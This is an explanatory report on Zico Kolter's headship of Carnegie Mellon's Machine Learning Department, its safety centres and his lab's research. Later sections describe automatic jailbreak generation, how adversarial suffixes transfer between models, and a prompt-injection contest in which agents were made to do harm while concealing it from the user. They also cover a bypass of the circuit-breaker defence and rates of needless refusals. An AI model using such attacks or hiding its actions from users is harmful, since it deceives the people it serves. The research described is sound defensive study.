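# Zico Kolter as head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department

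## The department and Kolter's appointment

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who studies how to make AI systems safer and harder to attack. On 15 June 2024 he became head of the Machine Learning Department (MLD) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs improve with experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. MLD belongs to the university's School of Computer Science (SCS), and much of Carnegie Mellon's AI research happens in the school's other units, including the Computer Science Department, the Robotics Institute and the Language Technologies Institute.

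Kolter also leads a research group, the Locus Lab, which existed before he became department head. His website lists him as a board member of OpenAI and as co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. At OpenAI he chairs the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay the release of a model. Because he holds so many roles, it is easy to credit the department with work that the lab or a company did. Attributing the work correctly depends partly on what a department head at Carnegie Mellon can decide, which is less than the title might suggest.

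### Terms

Much of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. An attack that works on one model often works on others too, which is called adversarial transfer, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

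Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when its input is unusual or hostile. Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. AI security is work to protect those systems from people who try to manipulate them or steal from them. Jailbreaks are a concern for both, since the attacker manipulates the model and may then misuse its output. Compute is processing power, meaning chips and time on them.

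### From research centre to department

MLD grew out of the Center for Automated Learning and Discovery (CALD), which dates from 1997. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning @ CMU*, the statistician Stephen Fienberg and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell were the main people behind it. Most of the first participants came from the Statistics Department and SCS, with some from philosophy, engineering, business and biology.

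CALD became a department gradually. It launched a master's in knowledge discovery and data mining in 1999. In 2002 it added a PhD in computational and statistical learning and restricted the master's to Carnegie Mellon PhD students. Once it had students, it began to hire its own faculty. By spring 2006 it had most of what a department has, and it petitioned the university to become one. Carnegie Mellon describes the result as the world's first academic department of machine learning. MLD now offers an undergraduate minor, master's degrees, a PhD in machine learning, and joint PhDs with statistics, public policy and neural computation.

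The university counts Kolter as the sixth head, but its announcements of new heads give only three predecessors. *Manuela Veloso Named Head of Machine Learning Department* (Spice, 2016) reported that Veloso, a roboticist, was taking over from Mitchell, the founding head. *Carnegie Mellon Names Rosenfeld Head of Machine Learning Department* (Cribbs, 2018) reported that Roni Rosenfeld, who works on speech technology and epidemic forecasting, would succeed Veloso on 1 July 2018.

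The missing names appear in a repost of the department's own history page by Iriondo, in *History of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon*:

| Head | Years |
|---|---|
| Tom Mitchell | 1997–1999 and 2002–2015 |
| Stephen Fienberg | 2000–2001 |
| Geoff Gordon (interim) | 2016 |
| Manuela Veloso | 2016–2018 |
| Roni Rosenfeld | from 2018 |

That makes five people before Kolter, who is the sixth. This is probably how Carnegie Mellon reached its count, which it has not explained. Reaching six requires including both Fienberg, who ran CALD before the department existed, and Gordon, who filled in briefly before Veloso. Kolter is the fourth permanent head since 2006. Mila's *Geoff Gordon*, a profile from the Quebec AI institute, confirms Gordon's interim headship. The repost is the only source for Fienberg's directorship. Rea's (2016) obituary, *Stephen E. Fienberg, 1942-2016*, gives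 his years as head of Statistics and as a dean and credits him with a key role in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, but does not mention the CALD post.

### The appointment

Rosenfeld announced in January 2024 that he would step down to concentrate on the Delphi Group, the epidemic-forecasting team he co-founded and co-leads. Mitchell chaired the search committee for his successor. When Carnegie Mellon announced Kolter's appointment, he was an associate professor in the Computer Science Department, with affiliations in the Robotics Institute, the Software and Societal Systems Department and the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. The university did not list MLD among his affiliations, so he came, at least formally, from outside the department.

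Mitchell called Kolter "a star researcher with a real understanding of how the field is evolving". He also cited Kolter's management experience and ideas for the future, and said he was fun to work with. Martial Hebert, the dean of SCS, pointed to Kolter's energy and research leadership at what he called a critical period for the department. In the remarks the university published, neither man gave safety as a reason for choosing Kolter, though the university described his research as largely about making deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) safer, more robust and more modular. Judging by the published reasons, the committee wanted a strong researcher who could run a department while the field was changing quickly, and there is little to suggest that it meant to turn MLD towards safety.

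Kolter had spent eleven years at SCS by then. *Zico Kolter*, Carnegie Mellon University's profile of him for journalists, lists a bachelor's degree from Georgetown, a PhD in computer science from Stanford in 2010 and a postdoctoral fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until 2012. He had been chief data scientist at C3.ai, an AI software company, and chief scientist of AI research at Bosch, the German engineering group, where he still has an advisory title. The university credits him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. By 2024 he was better known for showing how to generate jailbreaks automatically, and his lab was also studying how LLMs memorize their training data.

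He has since become a full professor, according to his website, although the heading of his university profile still gives his old rank. The profile still listed him as head of MLD in April 2026. His website also lists him as head but is undated, so there is no similar confirmation that he held the post in the last months of 2026.

### What a department head decides

A department head strongly influences who joins the faculty but does not make the final decision. Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Appointment and Tenure Policy* (1990), the Board of Trustees makes every appointment and grants every tenured (permanent) post on the president's recommendation. The head and faculty of suitable rank first prepare a recommendation. The dean adds a second recommendation and sends the file to the provost, the university's chief academic officer, who passes it to the president. A university committee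 of deans and faculty also reviews most senior appointments and all tenure decisions, but not the appointment of new assistant professors.

A head also can't simply block a colleague's promotion. Faculty members may ask for an early decision on promotion or tenure without the head's support, but they must agree in writing that the university may take a refusal into account the next time.

The decision to look for someone in the first place also involves the dean. McCullough (2004), in *Faculty Appointment Procedures Checklist*, set out the steps for the Mellon College of Science, a different part of the university:

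1. The dean and the provost approve the search.
2. The head brings the dean the names of the search committee and an estimate of what the hire will cost, including setup and renovation.
3. The department meets and votes on whether to make a candidate an offer.
4. The dean and the provost approve the offer letter.

This memo is old and comes from another college, so SCS may differ in detail, but the broad split looks similar. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Positions*, a call for applications for 2026, SCS advertised for all its departments at once and referred applicants to each department for its hiring priorities. Setting those priorities is probably a head's greatest influence on what a department will be working on in ten years.

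The head has much less influence over what the department works on now. The tenure policy leaves each faculty member free to determine how to contribute to the field, and obliges administrators to protect that freedom. Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure (RPT) Process*, a head who writes feedback for a colleague may suggest a narrower range of topics, but should not write "We expect to see a paper in journal X." So Kolter cannot order a professor in MLD to work on jailbreaks, or to stop. He has the same freedom as a professor, and would set his own lab's research agenda whether or not he ran the department.

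Whoever teaches a course chooses its material and format, but the policy treats teaching assignments, salary and space as administrative decisions. The head presumably makes or shapes many of them. A professor can take such a decision to an elected Faculty Review Committee, but only on grounds of academic freedom, improper procedure or discrimination.

Outside grants fund most research at this level, and the principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, needs the head's signature before an application leaves the university. Under Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Proposals* (1990), heads and deans sign to confirm that they support the proposal and that the department and college can settle any questions about space, facilities and personnel. A head could in principle hold up a grant by refusing to sign. But the principal investigator negotiates the technical side of the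 award, and only the provost or the associate provost for research can commit the university to it.

It is unclear how much money and compute an SCS head controls. In McCullough's checklist, the head estimates costs and the dean approves them, which suggests that the dean controls the larger sums. Fundraising may be the head's best way around this. Carnegie Mellon University's *Professor and Head of the Department of Engineering and Public Policy*, an advertisement for a College of Engineering headship that started in 2025, described a role leading strategic planning, building up fundraising and overseeing daily operations. If Kolter's job is similar, he can raise money for chips that individual professors could not afford, though he would be competing with other heads for the same donors.

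Department heads also oversee their faculty's outside work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Consulting by Faculty* (1990) allows tenure-track faculty an average of one day a week for paid outside activities and requires them to keep their department head informed about all such activities. When a company that a professor advises also wants to fund that professor's lab, the department has to approve, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Guidance for Consulting*. MLD's faculty disclose their outside work to Kolter, who is also a professor subject to these rules and has a lot of outside work himself.

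### Kolter's aims in 2024

Given these limits, it makes sense that Kolter talked mostly about people and resources in June 2024. He told the university that the department's biggest resource was its students, faculty and staff, and that he wanted them to have the influence on the field that they could and should have. That included "getting them the access to the models, data and compute that they need".

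All three can be hard for a university to get. Companies own many of the strongest models and do not always disclose what went into them. Kolter complained in the same announcement that people often use models without knowing what data they learned from, and argued that researchers need to understand how data and design choices in training change a model's later behaviour. That is hard to study if you can only query a finished model through a company's website. Better access would help safety research, but it would help nearly everyone else in the department just as much.

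Kolter said MLD already had people "at the forefront of ethics, safety, transparency and explainability". Transparency means openness about how a system works and what went into it, and explainability means being able to account for a model's output in terms a person can follow. Kolter expected these subjects to matter for policy as well as research. He also wanted researchers to assess the risks of AI while developing its core methods, and he stressed how quickly research in the field is now put to use. In most sciences an idea takes ten or twenty years to reach the world, he said, but machine learning results can be in products within months of publication.

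He attached no new course, centre, post or budget to these aims, which makes them hard to check. The department's public description of itself has hardly changed either. On the About page, Kolter, now speaking as head, gives biology, health and education as examples of MLD's work. The page's mission statement (to do leading research, develop a model curriculum and help society benefit from the results) matches the one that Iriondo reposted while Rosenfeld was in charge, and it does not mention safety. Universities rarely rewrite such pages, and do so mainly to attract students, so this is only weak evidence about Kolter's priorities.

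## Safety and security teaching and research in the department

The clearest addition to MLD's safety work since June 2024 is part of a course that Kolter teaches. MLD professors also study privacy, robustness and similar subjects, but some were doing so long before he became head. Two research centres with faculty from across the university, the Foundation and Language Model (FLAME) Center and the AI Measurement Science & Engineering center (AIMSEC), also do relevant work. There is no public sign that the department has its own programme or budget for safety, or a plan to hire people who work on it.

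### Teaching

Kolter first taught 10-202, Introduction to Modern AI, in spring 2026. The prefix 10 marks it as an MLD course. He also put a free version online for people outside Carnegie Mellon.

The course teaches students how LLMs work by having them build a small chatbot. It starts with linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results to make a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. Students then move on to neural networks, which alternate many such steps with other simple functions, and to the kind of network used in today's LLMs. A network trained only to predict text can continue a passage, but it isn't much use as a chatbot. The later lectures therefore cover instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers, and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers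 intend.

10-202 is an introduction to AI, and only one lecture on its schedule, on 15 April, is specifically about safety. The material on alignment and instruction tuning is also relevant, since developers use the same kind of training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. The course's main benefit for safety may be indirect, because students who have trained a chatbot themselves can see that refusal is a learned behaviour, which makes it less surprising that an unusual input can get around it.

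Students may use AI tools on their homework, although Kolter encourages them to write the version they hand in without AI. Most of the grade comes from in-class quizzes and exams, where they can't use AI, so a student who leaves the homework to a chatbot is likely to do poorly on them. In August 2026, Carnegie Mellon University featured Kolter in an article about how its teachers are adapting to generative AI, with an emphasis on problem-solving and critical thinking.

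It is unclear whether Kolter has taught 10-202 again since the spring. His *Courses* page lists only Graduate Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning Systems as current, but it links to a 2024 version of the first and is probably out of date. The page also links to a 2018 tutorial on adversarial robustness, so he was teaching this subject well before he ran the department. It is also unclear whether MLD offers a full course on AI safety or security.

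### Faculty and hiring

The research interests of MLD's professors include privacy and robustness (Virginia Smith), reliability (Pradeep Ravikumar) and LLM alignment (Aarti Singh), according to *Leadership*, Carnegie Mellon University's list of the people in the FLAME Center. All three joined the department years before Kolter became head, so their presence is not a result of his leadership.

Some of the university's other safety researchers have their main posts outside MLD. Aditi Raghunathan, who studies the robustness and reliability of LLMs, and Vincent Conitzer, who works on the conceptual side of AI safety, are in the Computer Science Department. *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* lists Computer Science as Conitzer's first affiliation and machine learning as one of several others. Hoda Heidari, who studies red teaming and risk assessment, divides her time between MLD and the Software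 and Societal Systems Department.

Work by Raghunathan and Heidari shows some of the research done around Kolter without him as a co-author. *Publications*, Carnegie Mellon University's list of papers by AIMSEC-affiliated faculty, includes *Memorization Sinks*, a 2025 paper by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan. LLMs sometimes memorize passages that appear repeatedly in their training data and later reproduce them word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private or under copyright. Removing a memorized passage after training is difficult because the parts of the model that store it also contribute to the model's general language ability.

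Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan tried to keep the two apart from the start:

1. During training, each document switches on its own small set of neurons, the same set every time the document comes up.
2. Those neurons tend to absorb the details peculiar to that document, while the neurons that all documents share learn more general patterns.
3. After training, the developer switches off the document-specific neurons, which removes much of the memorized text and leaves the general ability largely intact.

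They got this to work in models with around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with the leading commercial models. The method requires the developer to recognise when a document is repeated. It also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with existing models.

Heidari, an MLD professor, wrote the July 2025 report *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* with six co-authors. Cyber red teaming is the older practice of attacking an organisation's own computer systems to find weak points before a real attacker does. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon, published the report as one of its technical reports, so it would be misleading to call it MLD's.

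The department advertised for new professors about seven months into Kolter's headship. Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Department Tenure Track Faculty Positions* (2025) invited applications at every rank from assistant to full professor between 14 and 29 January 2025. The university said it would consider all areas of machine learning and AI, and did not single out safety or security.

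A broad advertisement lets a department take the best applicant in any field, but its members can still favour some subjects when they choose whom to interview. MLD did not advertise a preference for safety researchers, though it may have had an informal one. It is unclear whom the department has hired since June 2024, and whether any of them work on safety.

### The FLAME Center

Kolter's role is easiest to document at the Foundation and Language Model (FLAME) Center, where he is one of four leaders. The centre works on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Foundation and Language Model (FLAME) Center* describes the centre as a home for this research and a source of computing for its members.

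The other leaders are Raghunathan, Graham Neubig and Chenyan Xiong. MLD's head helps to run FLAME, but most of FLAME's leaders come from other departments, including Neubig and Xiong, who belong to the Language Technologies Institute. FLAME has 42 other members, with interests ranging from robotics to music. On a generous count, about a third list interests related to safety, such as privacy, reliability, ethics or evaluation. Kolter's own entry lists robustness and AI security first.

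FLAME divides its work into six areas. Only one, responsible development, covers security, along with bias and environmental impact. In that area, the university mentions research showing that people can make language models produce unintended output and can extract prompts (the instructions given to a model, which its operator may want to keep hidden). Much of the work in the other areas aims to make models more capable, cheaper to run or useful in new fields.

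It is harder to tell what FLAME itself has produced. The university credits it with models for mathematics, speech and code, and with widely used tests such as HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. But HotpotQA dates from 2018, before the term "foundation model" was in use. The list evidently includes work its members did before joining, and some of the work listed would surely have happened without the centre.

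FLAME's more distinctive contribution is probably its cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that researchers use to train and run large models. Kolter said in 2024 that he wanted to get more compute for people in the department, and a shared cluster is a practical way to do that. But FLAME was already running by September 2024, so it may have been planned before he became head.

The centre is also looking for outside money. Carnegie Mellon University's appeal to sponsors, *JOIN US!*, offers them contact with faculty and students and possibly priority on the cluster for research they sponsor. It names no current sponsor and gives no budget. If the cluster is busy, projects without a sponsor may have to wait longer, possibly including safety projects that companies have little reason to pay for. FLAME has not made public how it allocates the chips in practice.

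### AIMSEC

AIMSEC has a clearer safety purpose and a known budget, but Kolter has a smaller part in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a $6 million award for the centre in September 2024. Carnegie Mellon describes it as a university-wide centre based at Heinz College, its school of information systems and public policy, so it is not an MLD project. Ramayya Krishnan, then dean of Heinz, was to coordinate the research and is now research director.

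The centre studies how to test an AI system well enough to know whether it is safe to use. It sets out the steps in Carnegie Mellon University's *Our Approach*. Evaluators first define what the system is for and what data it needs, then test the model on existing data. If it does well enough, technical experts and people who know the field where it will be used try to make it fail. Finally, evaluators study how it affects real users, because a model can do well in the laboratory and still cause trouble in a hospital or a bank.

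The work planned under the grant was more specific. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, a copy of the federal grant record, lists these tasks among others:

- a practical classification of threats against LLMs
- a set of up-to-date attacks for testing new models
- measures of robustness that better reflect how a model would hold up in practice
- methods that provably protect confidential information, even at some cost in the exactness of the model's answers

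This is close to what Kolter's lab does, so it would be natural for him to help, but there is little evidence that he did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Leadership*, AIMSEC's list of its people, includes him as one of 27 affiliated faculty. It gives his expertise as energy sustainability, smart grids and optimization, which fits a course he taught in 2013 better than his current research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Block Center to be Key Partner in New AI Cooperative Research Center* names some, but not all, of the experts guiding the centre, and he is not among them. AIMSEC lists a 2025 paper he co-wrote, on the safety of AI agents that operate computers, among its affiliates' publications. That makes him a participant, but nothing suggests that he directs the centre's work or controls its money.

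That grant is small when spread across a university. It provided $3 million a year for two years, from 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2026. Divided equally among the 27 faculty now affiliated with AIMSEC, this would be about $110,000 each per year, probably about enough for one PhD student, but the centre also has to pay for staff and events.

For its first year or so, AIMSEC's most visible activity was a series of webinars on evaluation, including one on finance and one on health care. It has since become busier, according to Carnegie Mellon. In August 2026 it reported a method by Krishnan and Rema Padman that brought small models up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. The method could help rural hospitals that can't afford the large model, but it addresses cost more than safety.

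In September AIMSEC introduced MARS (Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox), an open-source environment for testing AI systems. MARS is the product closest to the centre's original purpose, because other researchers can use it to run their own tests and check results. It is unclear how many have done so, or whether MARS includes the attacks on LLMs that the grant called for.

In an October policy memo, Krishnan, Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar proposed a national network of accredited sites that would test software safely under shared rules and support organisations that can't afford testing. The sites would send verified findings to a platform that the SEI's CERT Coordination Center runs for handling software flaws. On 22 and 23 October, AIMSEC and Microsoft Research held a workshop to define common standards for evaluating AI agents. It was planned for 120 participants from universities, companies,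 civil society and government.

The workshop took place three weeks after the grant's original end date. NIST may have extended the grant, or the centre may have found other money. The copy of the grant record doesn't show which happened, because the record was last changed in October 2024.

### Other safety bodies at the university

Several other groups at Carnegie Mellon work on safety, security or AI policy and are easily confused with MLD. Kolter has no documented role in running any of the groups below.

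| Body | Where it sits | Known funders | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Center for Technology and Society | University centre, with Krishnan as faculty director | Unclear | Helping organisations to apply NIST's framework for managing AI risks |
| Center for Calibrated Trust, Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) | SEI | US Department of Defense | Helping the US military to judge whether it can trust an AI system |
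| AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) | SEI | Unclear | Analysing and responding to attacks on AI systems and other security incidents |
| Open Forum for AI | University initiative | Omidyar Network, NobleReach Foundation and the university | Strategy and policy for human-centred AI |
| Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI) | University research centre, where Conitzer works | Coefficient Giving | Anticipating the risks of future AI systems |

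Some of this started before Kolter became head. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023) reported the launch of AISIRT about six months before he took over. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches New Initiative for Human-Centered AI* announced the Open Forum shortly after he took over, but the forum has its own partners and funders.

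CoRe Safe AI takes a different approach from most of the work at FLAME and AIMSEC. Its *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* welcomes experiments on current models but warns that studying only those models could distract researchers from problems that later systems will bring. Conitzer also asks whether people in the field switch too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and findings about today's LLMs.

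One of his thought experiments imagines humans who are aligned with ants. They loyally kill anteaters and build bridges for their colony, but when the ants start dying for no obvious reason, they don't know what to do, or whether to do anything. The worry is that an AI could serve the goals people gave it and still fail those people in a situation nobody had thought about. A test for jailbreaks would not detect this failure, since no one is attacking the system. CoRe Safe AI was recruiting a postdoctoral researcher in October 2026, according to its *Connect*.

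## The Locus Lab's research and its link to the post

Kolter's best-known safety research comes from his own group, and much of it predates June 2024, so the headship can't have caused that work. He describes the Locus Lab's subject as machine learning "very broadly". Besides safety and robustness, the lab publishes on image generation, game theory and how networks learn.

### Before June 2024

The lab's early robustness research was mostly about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and in 2018 Eric Wong and Kolter published a way to train classifiers with a guarantee against changes below a certain size. A year later, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter got a similar guarantee by having the classifier label many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and taking the most common answer. Gray Swan lists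 both papers among its research, under the title *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, although they are years older than the company. According to an older biography of Kolter, Bosch funded much of the group's research.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues, including Kolter, showed that a program could generate jailbreaks automatically, and this study made the lab widely known.

The lab was also trying to define what it means for an LLM to memorize a text. One common test is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest. But a developer can hide memorization from this test by instructing the model not to quote the passage. Another test is whether any prompt produces the passage. This is too broad, since a user could paste in the whole passage and ask the model to repeat it.

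Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, dealt with both problems by measuring the length of the prompt. LLMs process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model M and a passage y, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the passage and |x*| is the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that passage. If the shortest prompt for a 30-token passage has 5 tokens, the ratio is 30 / 5 = 6. Schwarzschild and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if its ratio was above 1. Their reasoning was that a prompt much shorter than the passage can't contain all of it, so the rest must come from the model.

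Nobody can try every possible prompt, so they borrowed the search method from the lab's jailbreak study. The search starts with a prompt of five tokens. If it finds one that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. It may miss the shortest prompt, which would make the ratio too low. A high ratio is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a low ratio doesn't rule it out.

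Most of the tests used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations. The search never found a short prompt for random strings of tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the model was trained. This makes it unlikely that the method finds short prompts for any text it is given.

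The ratio was most useful for checking unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget 5% of them. After 16 steps the model could no longer give any of those answers word for word, but short prompts still drew out a considerable share of them.

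They hoped that courts and regulators would use the ratio in disputes over training data. That would be difficult without the developer's help, because the method requires access to the model's weights, and a court would also have to know whether the passage was in the training data. The ratio can mislead when a model can produce a very long answer to a short prompt without having memorized it. For example, a model can work out the answer to "Count from 1 to 1000."

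Circuit breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, were published in the month Kolter took over, so the research must have begun before then. Only part of that research is the lab's. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) state in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson did their part at Gray Swan and that Kolter contributed as an adviser to the company.

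A model can still produce a harmful answer once a jailbreak gets past its refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore tried to disrupt the model's representations, the internal states it computes on the way to an answer. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy on harmful and ordinary texts. The training minimized a weighted sum of two losses, which are measures of error:

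- **Rerouting loss**, on harmful texts: max(0, cos(r_original, r_new)). Here r_original and r_new are the two models' representations of the same text. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so this term pushes the new model's harmful states away from the original ones and stops once they are at right angles.
- **Retain loss**, on ordinary texts: ‖r_original − r_new‖, the distance between the two representations. This term keeps the new model close to the original when nothing harmful is going on.

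At first the rerouting loss gets nearly all the weight, but by the end of training the two losses have equal weight. When the new model starts a harmful answer, its internal states no longer support completing it, and the output tends to break down.

Zou and colleagues tested this on two open models, with nine kinds of attack as well as plain harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama model. Scores on a test of conversational ability barely changed, but the Llama model's rate of needless refusals in ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The results cover only single exchanges, and attacks may succeed more often over a longer conversation.

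In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later adapted one of the attacks and got past the defence every time. This suggests that the original tests overestimated the defence's robustness, though Schwinn cautioned that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks.

### Safety pretraining

The lab's most substantial safety project since Kolter became head concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually deal with safety afterwards. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argued that later training mostly hides what a model has learned from harmful text, and that developers should change the text itself. They did so in several steps:

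1. They used automatic classifiers to score web texts for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5.
2. They had an LLM rewrite texts with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
3. They turned the worst texts, with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
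4. They turned those conversations into articles that teach the same moral lessons.
5. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harm.

The tag is also useful when the finished model generates text. At each step, a program discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag, then chooses the most probable of the rest.

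Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and gave all of them ordinary safety training. They then trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this extra training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
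|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Timing also seems to matter, since adding the tags only after pretraining left the success rate at about 30%.

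These large differences appeared only after the extra mathematics training. Before it, harmful requests almost never succeeded against any of the models, including the one pretrained on unfiltered text. So the benefit is clearest for open models, which anyone can download and train further, and less clear for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The models were also tiny by the standards of 2026. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in needless refusals in their introduction, but they found no increase in their own test.

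*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by a different group, gives the general idea some support. It reported that adding synthetic texts during pretraining improved alignment and worked well alongside later training, with only a marginal effect on general ability.

In January 2026, several of the same researchers followed up with *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which compared starting the interventions at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through and 60% of the way through. If starting late works, a developer could save money by improving a model that is already half-trained.

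### Adversarial transfer and the Schmidt award

Researchers have known for years that attacks transfer between models, but they still don't fully understand why. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, awarded Kolter funding to study the causes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, his was one of 27 projects in the $10 million programme. An equal split would give each about $370,000, but it is unclear how much Kolter received. The programme also offers computing from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and access to models from OpenAI, where Kolter is a board member.

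Schmidt Sciences describes a plan to train a collection of LLMs that vary in ways related to transfer, then measure how far attacks carry over between them. This should be more informative than comparing existing models, which differ in many ways at once, because it is much easier to tell whether a difference matters when it is the only one between two models.

Kolter has published on transfer since then, but he has not published the experiment described in the plan. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied four existing open models. For each model they generated 10,000 attacks, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested whether an attack built for one request also worked on the others. They also tried attacks from one model on another. It is unclear whether the Schmidt award paid for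 any of this work.

Their analysis used each model's "refusal direction", which they found by subtracting the model's average internal state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. The further a request's state lies along this direction, the more the model treats it as something to refuse. Attacks transferred more easily when the request's state was not as far along this direction, and the attacks that pushed the state furthest back transferred best.

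Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less, explaining at most about 5% of the variation in whether an attack on one worked on the other. Attacks built on a model that was hard to jailbreak also worked better on an easy one than the other way round.

*AnchorRep* (2026), a study of a defence by other researchers, reports that among models from the same family, the similarity of two models' internal representations has a correlation of 0.91 with how well attacks transfer between them. But that figure leaves out a model called Hermes-2. Attacks built on Hermes-2 worked against two of its relatives 58% and 75% of the time, while attacks built on those relatives worked against Hermes-2 only 11% and 13% of the time. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain that gap by itself.

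Ball and colleagues went beyond correlations by altering the attacks, which made them succeed more often. They did not alter how the models were trained, which the Schmidt project was supposed to do, so the question about causes is still largely open.

### Recent work on agents

Kolter's other recent safety papers are mostly about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Gray Swan lists two from the past year. In one, from December 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared agents with penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems, on a live company network. They found that purpose-built agents could outperform 90% of the testers at a fraction of the cost.

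In March 2026 Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or piece of code that an agent will read. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

Kolter is one of 13 authors on the first paper and one of 31 on the second, so it would be an exaggeration to call either one the lab's own. The same is true of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with researchers from many universities, companies and institutes.

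### How the lab overlaps with the department

The lab had ties to MLD well before June 2024. When Kolter was an assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon listed him as an affiliated member of the department, so he was less of an outsider than the 2024 announcement makes him seem. He also supervised MLD students while his own post was in the Computer Science Department. A Carnegie Mellon student project page lists two, Zhili Feng and Yutong He, the latter supervised jointly with Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

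It is unclear who belongs to the lab now. Feng was in the fifth year of a PhD at that time and has probably left. The lab's recent papers list most authors under Carnegie Mellon without naming a department, so they don't show whether the share of MLD students has grown.

Kolter has also worked with MLD professors for years. dblp's bibliography *J. Zico Kolter* lists papers with Zachary Lipton from 2022 and with Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski from 2023. Lipton has a joint appointment in MLD and the business school, according to DeepAI's *Zachary C Lipton*. He co-wrote the papers on memorization and safety pretraining, and Risteski co-wrote the one on transfer. Kolter's October 2024 paper with Hoda Heidari may have been a new collaboration, but it was about explaining models' decisions, not security.

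The number of papers he publishes each year has not changed much, though their subjects have shifted more. *J. Zico Kolter*, another online bibliography, has 42 entries for 2023, 37 for 2024 and 34 for 2025 up to October, counting some papers twice because they first came out as preprints. Judging by titles, about a quarter of the 2023 entries concern safety, security or memorization, compared with about a seventh for 2024 and a third for 2025. Several of the 2023 papers are on image classifiers, while nearly all the 2025 papers are about LLMs and agents.

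This change probably had more to do with the whole field's move towards LLMs and agents, and with Kolter's work with Gray Swan, than with his headship. About five of the twelve or so safety entries for 2025 also appear on Gray Swan's list.

### What the research and the post owe each other

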